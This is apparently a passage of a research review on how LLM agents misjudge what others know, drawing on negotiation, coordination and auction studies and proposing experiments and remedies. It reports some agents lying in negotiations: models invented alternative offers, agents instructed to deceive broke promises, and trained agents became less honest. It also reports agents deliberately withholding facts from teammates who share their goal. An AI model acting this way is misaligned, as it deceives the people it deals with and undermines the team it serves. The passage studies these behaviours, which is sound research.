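All the results for untrained models in *Used Car Salesbots?* come from a model playing against itself. Self-play can't easily explain why the uninformed side gained, because both copies have the same habits and the gain appeared in both roles. But it may affect the size of the gain, since a model that concedes easily faces an opponent that does the same.

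Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the choice of opponent can matter as much as the information did in the rice sale. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that lacked it. In self-play, the informed buyer averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When models from two providers negotiated, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

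Qwen buyers may have earned their 70% share in self-play mainly because they faced weak sellers, not because they used their information well. The best Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other providers' models. *Who Should Know What?* adds that the order of moves matters, and that an informed agent that moves second can get less than its uninformed counterpart. The informed agent also got less in the rice sale, where the offers were simultaneous.

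### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Miceli-Barone and colleagues propose using scripted opponents, pairing different models and varying the width of the ranges. A test for projection would also need to vary what the informed agent is told in its prompt about its counterpart. For example, the seller could know both limits and face a scripted buyer whose later bids follow a fixed schedule. The experimenter would vary the buyer's opening bid and tell the seller either that the buyer knows the floor or that the buyer doesn't.

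If anchoring is the cause, the seller should concede more after an extreme opening bid, whatever it is told about the buyer's knowledge. If the seller has a habit of settling, it should concede about the same amount in every version. A seller that fully projects should also ignore this information. To distinguish it from a seller with a habit of settling, the experimenter would have to ask the seller how likely the buyer is to know the floor, as well as record its offers.

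If a seller asks for less when its prompt states that the buyer knows the floor, it can't be projecting fully, but it could still be projecting partly. The direct question is useful here too. Replacing the scripted buyer first with a copy of the seller and then with a different model would show how much self-play adds to projection.

### What an opponent can exploit

Training can make an agent much better at exploiting its counterpart. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the agent's own profit. When they trained an informed buyer, the price in completed deals fell by 45% of the surplus. When they trained an informed seller, the price rose by 35% with one training algorithm and by 47% with another. Prices moved in the same directions for goods costing up to $10,000. The trained agents also became less honest.

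Against a seller trained with the second algorithm, an untrained buyer paid slightly more than its own ceiling on average. It lost about 3% of the surplus per completed deal, whereas it had made a profit against the untrained seller. The paper's figures for the drop from profit to loss don't quite match its figures for the price, but both show the buyer making a loss. The seller's tougher bargaining also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points.

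This is the clearest case of exploitation in the study, but it doesn't look like projection. A deal requires the bid to be at least as high as the ask, and the price is their midpoint, so the price can never exceed the bid. A buyer that paid more than its ceiling must therefore have bid more than its ceiling, which means it failed to respect its own limit, whatever it believed about the seller's knowledge. The untrained Qwen3-8B was also an unusual opponent, because its uninformed buyers didn't show the advantage found in the other models.

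Exploited agents in other studies also often accept deals at a loss. In the tournament, o3 played the buyer in some negotiations where no profitable price existed, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 9.5%, but o3 sellers never did when facing a copy of themselves. Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models. Accepting losses seems to become rarer as models improve, but there is no comparable evidence on whether projection does.

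Training two roles at once can also reduce total surplus. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one trained model for both buyer and seller, the agents closed fewer deals, and the surplus fell by up to 14% of what was available when only one side was informed. In one sale of salt with both sides trained this way, the seller asked $7.00 and the deal closed at $6.50, above the buyer's ceiling of $6.17, though the messages were bland and friendly throughout.

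An opponent could exploit projection more directly by bluffing that it already knows the other side's limit. A search for published tests of this bluff found none. The nearest evidence is in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. But such a lie is about the bluffer's own options, and a seller could believe it without thinking that the buyer knows the seller's lowest acceptable price.

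Something like the bluff happened by accident in one of the trials that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce. Neither GPT-5.2 agent knew the other's limit, but the buyer's opening bid of $1.20 for two pounds of bananas was exactly the seller's floor. In the next round, the seller wrote that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum". It may have inferred from the bid that the buyer already knew, or it may just have been explaining why it couldn't accept. It still sold the bananas for $1.55, close to the even split of $1.60, so revealing its floor didn't cost it much.

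A simple experiment could follow up on this accident. A scripted buyer could open either exactly at the seller's floor or a few cents away, and either claim to know the floor or send a neutral message. If the claim lowers the seller's price and raises the seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer knows the floor, the bluff has worked by changing the seller's belief. If the price falls but the estimate stays near zero, the seller has given in to pressure, and correcting its beliefs about the buyer wouldn't help.

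## Joint tasks and coordination between agents that know different things

A seller that settles for too little might be projecting, bluffing badly or trying to please the buyer. When two agents share a goal, neither has a reason to hide anything or hold out for more, so strategy can't explain their failures. Teams of agents still fail, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six ways, including "deficient theory of mind", in which agents make wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do. Information projection is only one error of this kind.

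### Choosing the same word without talking

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game around tracking who knows what. Two copies of a model each get a profession, such as tailor and surgeon, and the same four words: "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win if they choose the same word without communicating. The prompt states who knows whose profession. In the table, the expected words come from Rocca and colleagues, and the last column shows what the definition of information projection implies for the same prompts.

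| Condition | What the players know | Expected word | A projecting tailor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Each knows the other's profession | stitches | stitches |
| Unequal | Only the tailor knows its partner's profession | scalpel | stitches |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows its partner's profession | bicycle | fabric |

In the equal condition, the players have no private knowledge to project. In the unequal condition, the surgeon knows only its own profession, so it should choose "scalpel" and the tailor should choose it too. A tailor that projects thinks the surgeon knows its partner is a tailor, as in the equal condition, and chooses "stitches". In the zero-knowledge condition, a tailor that projects chooses "fabric" because it thinks its partner knows its profession and will choose the same word. The surgeon chooses "scalpel" for the same reason, and they lose. In both the unequal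 and zero-knowledge conditions, the wrong word seems the better choice to a projecting player once ρ exceeds ½.

Fourteen models played 90 games each, covering ten pairs of professions, three conditions and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word almost every time in the equal and unequal conditions. Most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, reached it in fewer than half of the equal games and about 20% to 30% of the unequal ones. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word once in 16 games. In the zero-knowledge condition, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games when the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

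Projection can't cause the failures in the equal condition, because both players know everything. A model that misses "stitches" there has some other trouble with the words or the game, and presumably has the same trouble in the harder conditions.

In the unequal condition, the informed player usually caused the failure by choosing either its own word or the shared one. Only choosing the shared word is consistent with information projection. A tailor that knows its partner is a surgeon but still chooses "fabric" is probably just picking the word it associates with itself.

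With zero knowledge, games usually failed because at least one player chose its own word. Projection predicts this, but a player that never thought about its partner would do the same. Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. It often found that models that chose their own word had also invented or ignored facts about what the partner knew, which is decent evidence that a mistaken belief contributed. But in many losing games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly in its reasoning and still made the wrong choice, as in *SimpleToM*.

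The scoring also favors one way of thinking about the game. A tailor that sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that its partner is a surgeon. If the surgeon makes the same kind of guess from "fabric", both can sensibly choose "stitches", but Rocca and colleagues would count their agreement as accidental. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its high score may partly come from making the same associations when it plays as when it wrote them.

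In Madarász's model, projection would not necessarily prevent coordination in these games. A surgeon who expects the tailor to choose "scalpel" would still choose it after learning that her partner is a tailor, so this equilibrium remains. But players who meet once have no such expectation and must guess which word the other finds obvious. Projection might therefore do less harm between agents that work together repeatedly and remember what happened.

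### Groups in which each member holds a different fact

Psychologists have studied a related problem in groups since the 1980s. In a *hidden profile* task, the facts that the whole group shares favor the wrong choice, while each member also knows a fact that nobody else does. The group can find the right answer only by pooling the unshared facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests language model agents on such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send evacuees. All of them know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason to avoid the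 tunnel to East Town. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which still has a driveway.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their members did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

An agent that thinks everyone has read the same briefing has little reason to mention its own fact, so projection would produce this failure. To see how much this belief matters, one can compare different instructions. Li, Naito and Shirado tried several with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

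| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Prompt says that the agents' information differs | 36.7% |
| Prompt tells the agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Every agent starts with all the facts | 73.3% |

Telling the agents that their information differed closed about a quarter of the 50-point gap. On these figures, the belief that everyone has the same facts explains a modest part of the failure, or a larger part if the agents read the correction but didn't act on it. The belief may have been reasonable, since the ordinary prompt didn't say whether the briefings differed. To measure ρ, the experimenters would have had to state how likely a difference was.

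The agents had little trouble using the facts once someone stated them. When the researchers forced every agent to disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

People have a milder version of the same problem. Human groups got the three tasks right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse than people when it had to pool them.

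These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) still starts from the premise that agents don't reliably combine what each has observed, but some small models now handle simpler exchanges well. In an experiment in Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knew an error code and another had the manual with instructions for each code. When the first agent could state its code before the second replied, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send information in limited space without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly.

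A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases. It answered 35 correctly, about what one would expect if it guessed whenever the code was missing. It may have left the code out because it thought its partner already knew it, or because it couldn't follow the procedure. Chu and Shen also ran cases in which both agents knew the code. Asking the first agent in each case whether its partner knew the code would help separate the two explanations.

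Information can also get lost when nobody has a mistaken belief. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only how likely the order and the delivery are to match, both correctly say 50%, and neither learns anything. In a similar task with several product features, exchanging probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while exchanging the features themselves gave 60. Agents that share their conclusions but not their evidence can therefore look as if they were projecting.

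### A leader that can see and a follower that can't

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, report a curse of knowledge in agents searching a simulated house. A leader that knows where every object is guides a follower, which sees objects only within two meters, to a target such as an apple. The leader saw the target in 35 of 100 episodes, but the team succeeded in only 17. They conclude that about half of the workable plans failed because the leader didn't allow for what the follower couldn't see.

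Other figures in the paper make this doubtful. A single agent with full sight reached the target in only 16% of episodes, so the guided follower did as well as an agent that had no partner to misunderstand. An agent with the follower's limited sight reached it alone in 11%, and chance could easily produce a difference of six episodes in 100. The paper also sometimes describes the 35% as the share of episodes in which the leader saw the target, and sometimes as the share in which it reached it. If the leader only saw it, some gap would remain even with perfect instructions, because spotting an apple is easier than walking to it.

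The leader and follower didn't really have separate knowledge either. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote both parts in a single context window that contained everything each of them could see, and it was told not to let the follower use the leader's information. It therefore had access to the follower's view when it wrote the leader's instructions. It might still have failed to use that view, much as the models in Zhang's scenes let Mira repeat what she hadn't heard. But in the main example, the leader tells the follower to move left without considering which way the follower is facing, which could be a simple geometry mistake. The episode appears twice in the paper, and in the other version the leader tells the follower to move forward.

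Baek and colleagues treat the follower's questions as the cause of success, but this claim is weaker still. The follower asked 2.00 questions on average in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions either way. The follower decided when to ask, so it may have asked more in rooms where it could see a sofa or a table to ask about, and those rooms may have been easier to navigate. An experimenter could rule this out by allowing questions in a random half of the episodes and giving each agent its own context window.

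### Building from three separate views

Even with separate context windows, a team might fail because its members know different things or because they communicate badly. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, ran a task that helps to tell these apart. Three directors each see one side of a small block structure and tell a builder, who sees none of the sides, which blocks to place. The table shows how much of the structure the agents added in 20 turns with GPT-4.1-mini in every role:

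| Condition | Progress, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One builder that sees all three sides | 62.4 |
| Three directors and a builder that all see every side | 10.1 |
| Three directors that each see one side, and a builder that sees none | 5.8 |

Most of the loss appears when the agents have to work through messages, even though they can all see everything. Hiding the sides adds a loss of 4.3 points, less than that difference's standard error of about 4.9. The first drop is somewhat inflated because the software also suggested three legal moves to the lone builder each turn. Still, anyone comparing only the first and last conditions would have attributed the losses to hidden information, when they mostly had other causes.

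VanderHoeven and colleagues also found that, among the faults in directors' messages, inaccurate descriptions did the most damage, followed by irrelevant instructions, such as a request to change a side that was already complete. Excessive length did less harm, and giving two instructions at once did the least. A director that projected its own knowledge onto the builder would tend to say too little, because it would think the builder already knew the details. The researchers measured how much directors said by message length, which can't show whether a short message left out something the builder needed.

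A builder can make up for a vague instruction by asking about it. In a recording of people doing the same task, a director says only "The long", and the builder learns the colors of the blocks by asking questions. The failure analysis of the simulated version counts a request for clarification as a failed move, so a careful builder can look worse than one that guesses.

### Agents that don't ask and agents that don't answer

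*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents separately on sharing information and asking for it. Its 160 workplace scenarios each involve three to five agents, who have private facts, rules about which of them they may share, and a list of who is likely to know about which subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.75 for sharing what it should but only 0.22 for asking for what it needed. Across the six models, agents never asked in 79.8% of the cases that counted as failed inquiries. In the rest, they asked the wrong colleague or used the wrong channel.

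An agent can score low for asking and still learn what it needs, because the score counts only deliberate requests. GPT-5 also scored 0.98 for how quickly its agents acquired the facts they needed, so their colleagues must have volunteered many of them, leaving the agents less to ask about.

An agent that fails to ask for a fact doesn't have that fact, so the failure isn't information projection. Projection would be more likely to affect what an agent shares, and one comparison suggests that keeping track of others' knowledge matters there. GPT-4o scored 0.54 for sharing when it kept notes on what its colleagues knew and wanted, but 0.47 when it kept equally long notes on its own plans. For asking, it scored 0.27 with notes on its colleagues and 0.33 with notes on its own plans. Some failures to share may therefore come from losing track of what others know, while asking seems to depend more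 on an agent noticing what it doesn't know.

Some agents don't share a fact even after someone asks for it. In an experiment by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model needed facts from each other to complete tasks. The prompt told them to maximize the group's total revenue, a public list showed who had which fact, and sending one cost nothing. The researchers then let software handle either the requests or the replies. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of what a perfect team would achieve:

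| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The three OpenAI models could ask for facts and use them, but often failed to supply them when asked. Projection can't explain this, because a request makes it obvious that the other agent lacks the fact. Yadav and colleagues found explicit decisions to withhold information in the private reasoning of the weaker performers. Withholding may not fully explain o3-mini's failures, since it answered 94.6% of requests when the agents did everything themselves. The large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

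Giving agents a shared goal in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. Before concluding that an agent failed to share a fact because of projection, researchers need to know whether it would have shared the fact if asked.

### Does ignorance look like bad faith?

The theory of false antagonism predicts that agents who project their private knowledge will mistake a partner's uncertainty for opposition. A search of preprints found no experiment that tests whether language model agents read a partner's ignorance as refusal or bad faith. The closest evidence concerns accidents, open disagreements and judgments about motives.

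In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Software reversed 10% of the moves, so a player couldn't tell whether its partner had defected on purpose. After both had defected, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time if they couldn't send messages and 22% of the time if they could.

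In one game without messages, both agents had concluded by round 20 that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. Their suspicion had some basis, since the feud included a deliberate defection in round 6. But the game shows how projection could start a feud. If an agent knows that the software reversed its move and assumes that its partner knows this too, the partner's retaliation will look like unprovoked hostility. An experimenter could check for this projection by asking the agent how likely its partner is to know that the move was an accident.

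Dishonest agents can use the same messages that clear up honest mistakes to make excuses. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round when the agents could send messages and 3.76 when they couldn't.

Agents also disagree when they work toward the same goal. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), agents solving mazes together disagreed in about half of the runs examined, sometimes about what a cell contained and sometimes about where to go. Two copies of the same model were less likely to disagree, so self-play may understate conflict between agents from different companies. But the disagreements don't show that either agent doubted the other's good faith.

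Other evidence suggests that models are too trusting. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents that exchanged messages across a network generally accepted what their neighbors told them, even when it was wrong. Some also adopted a strategy without telling anyone, as we would expect if they thought it was obvious. In several cases, agents that noticed a conflict between other agents' answers helped resolve it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models attribute too little malice to people in written scenarios. Reading about a quarrel is different from taking part in one, but this result doesn't support the idea that models assume the worst by default. In the rice sale, bids below the seller's floor rarely prevented a deal.

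An unfavorable judgment might not change what an agent does, either. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents that made risky decisions together. How the agents divided responsibility for the decisions didn't predict how far they compromised, though in people it did. An experiment on bad faith would therefore have to record both what an agent thinks of its partner and how it treats that partner.

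The supplier that can deliver a week early at no cost would make a good test case. Suppose the buyer's agent has a 50% chance of wanting early delivery. It asks for it if it wants it and knows that it is free, and otherwise says nothing. The prompt tells the supplier's agent all this, and adds that the buyer's agent hasn't seen the delivery costs. When the buyer's agent says nothing, its silence is uninformative, so the supplier's agent should still put the chance that it wants early delivery at 50%. If the supplier's agent gives probability ρ to the buyer's agent knowing the costs, it will instead estimate

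(1 − ρ) / (2 − ρ),

which is 33% at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1. An estimate below 50% would be evidence of false antagonism. To find out whether the supplier's agent also suspects bad faith, the experimenter could ask it why the buyer's agent said nothing, then see whether it offers worse terms in the next deal.

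## Ways to reduce the error or its cost

An agent that projects reads its own secret, misjudges whether the other side knows it, and makes an offer. The rules of the negotiation then determine whether that offer leads to a deal and at what price. Developers can intervene at any of these stages by changing what the model reads, how it reasons, who carries information between the parties, or the rules themselves. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from related problems such as role-play and auctions, not from negotiating agents known to project.

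### Keeping the secret out of the forecast

Zhang compared several ways to stop role-playing models from giving characters knowledge they shouldn't have. The most reliable was the *character view*, in which software edits the scene before the model reads it. The software keeps every event the character can perceive and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across 11 open-weight models, this cut net use of hidden facts from 60.7 points to zero, and the models used permitted facts as often as before. Deleting the hidden events instead of replacing them also stopped characters from using hidden facts. But in a test with four models, characters then mentioned the visible part of an event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

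The other methods leave the filtering to the model, with mixed results. When Zhang asked models to list only what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list, the leak fell by about 65% on average and use of permitted facts fell by 2 points. Results varied by model. Four left the hidden facts out of their lists and leaked almost nothing afterward, while GLM-4.7-Flash included them in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Asking the model to rewrite the whole scene from the character's point of view removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reported only that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese, and use of permitted private messages fell by 41 points across six models.

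A developer could use separate model calls to work out what a price is worth to a negotiator and to predict whether the other side will accept it. A rice seller needs its floor price for the first job, because without it the seller couldn't tell a good bid from a loss. Predicting whether an uninformed buyer will accept a price doesn't require the floor, so the developer could leave it out of that call.

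The first call would read the shared transcript and whatever the buyer has been told, but not the floor, and estimate the chance that the buyer accepts each price on a list. Suppose it estimates 90% for $1.80 and 100% for $1.50. A second step, which has access to the floor, multiplies each chance by the profit at that price. The expected profits are 72 cents and 50 cents, so the seller asks $1.80. The developer would have to fix the list of prices in advance, since a list that started at $1.05 would hint at the floor. The forecaster should also have no stake in the negotiation, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the uninvolved reader's own point table affected its estimate of what a negotiator wanted.

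This arrangement gets harder when the floor may really have leaked. The developer could run the forecast twice, once for a buyer who knows the floor and once for a buyer who doesn't, and average the results, weighted by the chance of a leak. Suppose an informed buyer would accept $1.80 only 10% of the time and the true chance of a leak is 20%. The chance of acceptance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and asking $1.80 is still best, with an average profit of 59 cents.

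But separate calls still need the 20% probability of a leak as an input. A seller with ρ = 0.5 would put it at 60%, which lowers its estimates of the chance of acceptance to 42% and of the average profit to 34 cents, so it would ask $1.50 after all. Separate calls can therefore correct the curse of knowledge, but they correct information projection only if the probability of a leak comes from a source other than the seller, such as a platform's log of what each side has received.

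### Beliefs that someone can check

If no such log exists, the agent could privately record its estimate of what the counterpart knows, as agents in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) do with their estimates of the counterpart's limit. For each of the agent's secrets, the record could list the chance that the counterpart knows it and the message that revealed it. Software could then flag an agent that puts the chance at 60% without citing any message.

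Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, built a record of this kind for beliefs about preferences. They used transcripts of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranked the three items, so there were six possible rankings. The first version of the system, called the teacher, used a small language model to score how well the conversation fit each ranking and a standard formula to turn the scores into probabilities. Cui and Lin then trained a student model with 8 billion parameters to write out the six probabilities before its action and message.

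They graded the probabilities with the Brier score,

Brier score = ⅙ × the sum of (probability given to a ranking − 1 if it is the true one, 0 if not)².

Lower scores are better. An agent that is certain scores 0 if it is right and 0.333 if it is wrong, and one that gives all six rankings the same probability scores 0.139. Over 1,054 turns, the teacher averaged 0.085 and the student 0.114. A much larger model with 70 billion parameters, guided only by a prompt, scored 0.194. That is worse than giving every ranking the same probability, and matches the score of an agent that is always certain but right only 42% of the time. The larger model's score may be a little unfair, because Cui and Lin estimated its probabilities from the votes of just five runs.

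The student's record was fairly accurate, but its actions hardly depended on it. When Cui and Lin replaced the record with the correct ranking before the student chose what to do, its action changed on only 1.5% of turns. In 181 turns where they could compare the student's action with its own record's recommendation, the two matched 42% of the time, whether the record was right or wrong. A version trained without any record matched people's decisions slightly better. If a seller's record works the same way, correcting the chance of a leak from 60% to 20% would leave its price at $1.50.

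The car sellers studied by Cosentino and colleagues had a similar weakness. They identified the buyer's priorities but got little in return for satisfying them. Software could calculate the offer from the record, as Cui and Lin's teacher does, but even this may not improve the deals. When Cui and Lin replaced the teacher's beliefs with equal probabilities for all six rankings, its planner agreed slightly more often with people's decisions to accept or reject, scoring 0.926 instead of 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People's decisions aren't necessarily good, so the beliefs may still have been useful, but the experiment doesn't show that they were.

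### Asking before assuming

Another way to find out what a partner knows or needs is to ask. In *Emergence*, the household search by Baek and colleagues, followers asked about twice as many questions in successful episodes as in unsuccessful ones, though this is only a correlation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) controlled who could ask in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents had to sort objects into bins, but each had only some of the sorting rules and didn't know which ones its partner had. Some pairs could only volunteer rules, some could share a rule only when asked about it, some could do both, and some couldn't communicate.

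Pairs of agents that relied on questions generally did better than pairs that could only volunteer information, because volunteered rules were often redundant or irrelevant to the partner. With the strongest version of Llama 3.1, pairs that could both ask and volunteer did best. But some pairs that couldn't communicate also solved more than 81% of the puzzles, apparently by memorizing likely moves, so success in this game isn't always a sign of good communication. When 30 people played with the agents, they found the silent ones more confusing, although games with them took about as many steps.

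Peng and colleagues also tested a program that checked up to four possible moves and chose the first that didn't break the rules, repeat information already shared or conflict with what the agent could work out. With this program, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% to 80%. A similar program for negotiations could keep a log of what each side has said and stop a supplier's agent from writing "as you know, early delivery is free" when nobody has told the buyer.

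These experiments changed what agents could do, so they are only indirect evidence that prompting an agent to ask before it assumes would help. Asking is also riskier in a negotiation than in a puzzle. A seller that asks "do you know my floor?" invites a bluff, because the buyer gains by saying yes. Questions about possible shared interests are safer. If the supplier can deliver a week early at no cost, its agent could ask whether that would help, instead of inferring from the buyer's silence that it wouldn't.

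### A confidential go-between

Negotiators who won't ask or answer such questions directly may answer them for a neutral party. In Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment with 344 people, GPT-4.1 was the neutral party for about half of the pairs, and the other pairs kept their original deals. The model read the finished deal and the transcript, then interviewed each side. A second GPT-4.1 agent used both interviews to write a proposal, which either side could veto.

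Both sides accepted 65 of the 75 proposals, which mostly added terms about payment dates and the transfer of the domain. People who had the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for people without one.

People have a reason to be franker after they reach a deal. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch hides the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could charge more if he knew about it. Once they have a deal, the seller can't raise the price without her consent, so she can mention the deadline and may learn that the seller also wants to close quickly. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. After the auction, winning suppliers recommended that location 94% of the time, compared with 42% for bidders asked beforehand.

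A go-between that hears both sides can notice that neither mentioned free early delivery. But a supplier that thinks everyone knows about it might not tell the go-between either, so the go-between should also ask about facts that seem too obvious to mention. This remedy can recover value that both sides lost, but it can't do much for a seller that has already asked too little. If the rice seller sold at $1.50 because it thought the buyer knew its floor, the buyer would veto any proposal to raise the price.

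The size of the benefit is uncertain because Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than the value of the deals. The pairs without a go-between also had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention or from hearing that a proposal is good for both sides. Older software did much worse at improving finished deals: in one study they cite, only 21 of 163 inefficient deals improved. That software relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and people had to reopen the talks themselves.

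The parties must trust the go-between with the facts they kept from each other. The go-between could reveal a secret without stating it. For example, if it proposes a new clause that requires transfer within two days, the seller can infer that the buyer is in a hurry. The seller will still know this after rejecting the proposal, which matters if the two will deal again. The go-between could also favor one side when several proposals would be acceptable to both, and neither party could easily tell.

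The company that runs the service may have a conflict of interest. Legal scholars disagree about whether a business with duties to its shareholders can also be loyal to its users. Yang and Nyarko think this objection has less force when the service handles a single deal and doesn't make money from what it learns. Zhang found that open-weight models often repeat private messages, which is a good reason to give each interview its own context window if the parties are agents.

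### Rules that make the other side's knowledge irrelevant

A negotiation can also have rules under which projection does no harm. Madarász proves that this holds when nobody would want to change strategy after learning everyone's private information, a situation economists call an *ex-post equilibrium*. His proof requires the equilibrium to be *strict*, meaning every other action would have left the player worse off.

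The proof follows from the imaginary opponent in his model, who differs from the real one only in knowing more. If the extra knowledge gives him no reason to act differently, he does exactly what the real opponent does. The projecting player's expected payoff is then

(1 − ρ) × U(s, real opponent's strategy) + ρ × U(s, real opponent's strategy) = U(s, real opponent's strategy),

so ρ drops out. She is still wrong about what he knows, but the mistake no longer affects her choice.

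Suppose two agents bid for a bag of rice at an auction. The rice is worth 40, 80 or 120 cents to each of them, with equal probability, and neither knows the other's value. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid, an agent that values the rice at 80 cents should bid 80. If the rival bids 40, the agent wins and gains 40 cents, and a higher bid wouldn't lower the price. If the rival bids 120, the agent could win only by paying 120 and losing 40 cents. By bidding 80, the agent gains 13.3 cents on average.

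Now suppose the rival knows that the agent's value is 80 cents. A rival that values the rice at 40 cents could win only by paying 80, and one that values it at 120 cents already wins and pays 80. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the leak gives the rival no advantage over the agent.

This equilibrium isn't strict. The rival with a value of 40 cents could bid 79 without lowering its own payoff, which would raise the price the agent pays. Madarász's theorem therefore doesn't literally cover the second-price auction, although he applies it there. The conclusion still holds, because 80 cents is the agent's best bid whatever the rival does.

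In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, how far below 80 cents the agent should bid depends on what it expects from the rival. In the ordinary equilibrium, it picks a bid at random between 40 and 60 cents, with lower bids less likely, and any bid in that range earns it 13.3 cents on average. An agent that projects thinks the rival may know its value. If such a rival valued the rice at 80 or 120 cents, it would bid 60 to beat anything the agent was likely to offer. The agent therefore bids just over 60. In cents, the full results under Madarász's private version of projection are:

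| | Second-price auction, with or without projection | First-price auction, no projection | First-price auction, both project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid if the value is 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bid if the value is 80 | 80 | 40 to 60 | just over 60 |
| Bid if the value is 120 | 120 | 60 to 80 | just over 80 |
| Seller's average revenue | 62 | 62 | 69 |

The seller gains 7 cents from the bidders' mistake in the first-price auction and nothing in the second-price one. As in hide and seek, the bids jump at any ρ above zero because the agent was indifferent among them. Real agents probably wouldn't react so sharply.

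In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), most models also did better under second-price rules than first-price rules. GPT-4o's bids missed the equilibrium by 27.6% of the average equilibrium bid in first-price auctions and by 8.7% in second-price ones, while people missed by about 25% and 6%. When GPT-4o missed in first-price auctions, it bid too high 86% of the time. An agent that projects would do this, but so might one that didn't know how far to lower its bid. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it bids, missed by 0.2% or less under both rules. The right first-price bid with three bidders and evenly spread values is a textbook result (two thirds of one's value), so this accuracy may not carry over to less familiar negotiations.

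An agent also has to understand that the rules protect it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with four models from 2024 and 2025. The models bid below their values on average, usually because they reasoned as if the winner paid its own bid. A short statement that the bid determines who wins but not what the winner pays reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, on values of up to $49. Describing what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. All four models also came closer to bidding their true values when the sealed bid was replaced with a rising price at which each agent says only whether it will stay in.

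In a second-price auction, telling the models to think about their opponents raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. The same prompt might not hurt a negotiator, because opponents' beliefs matter a lot in haggling but are irrelevant in that kind of auction. More capable models were already bidding close to their true values, so these aids would now make little difference to the best agents.

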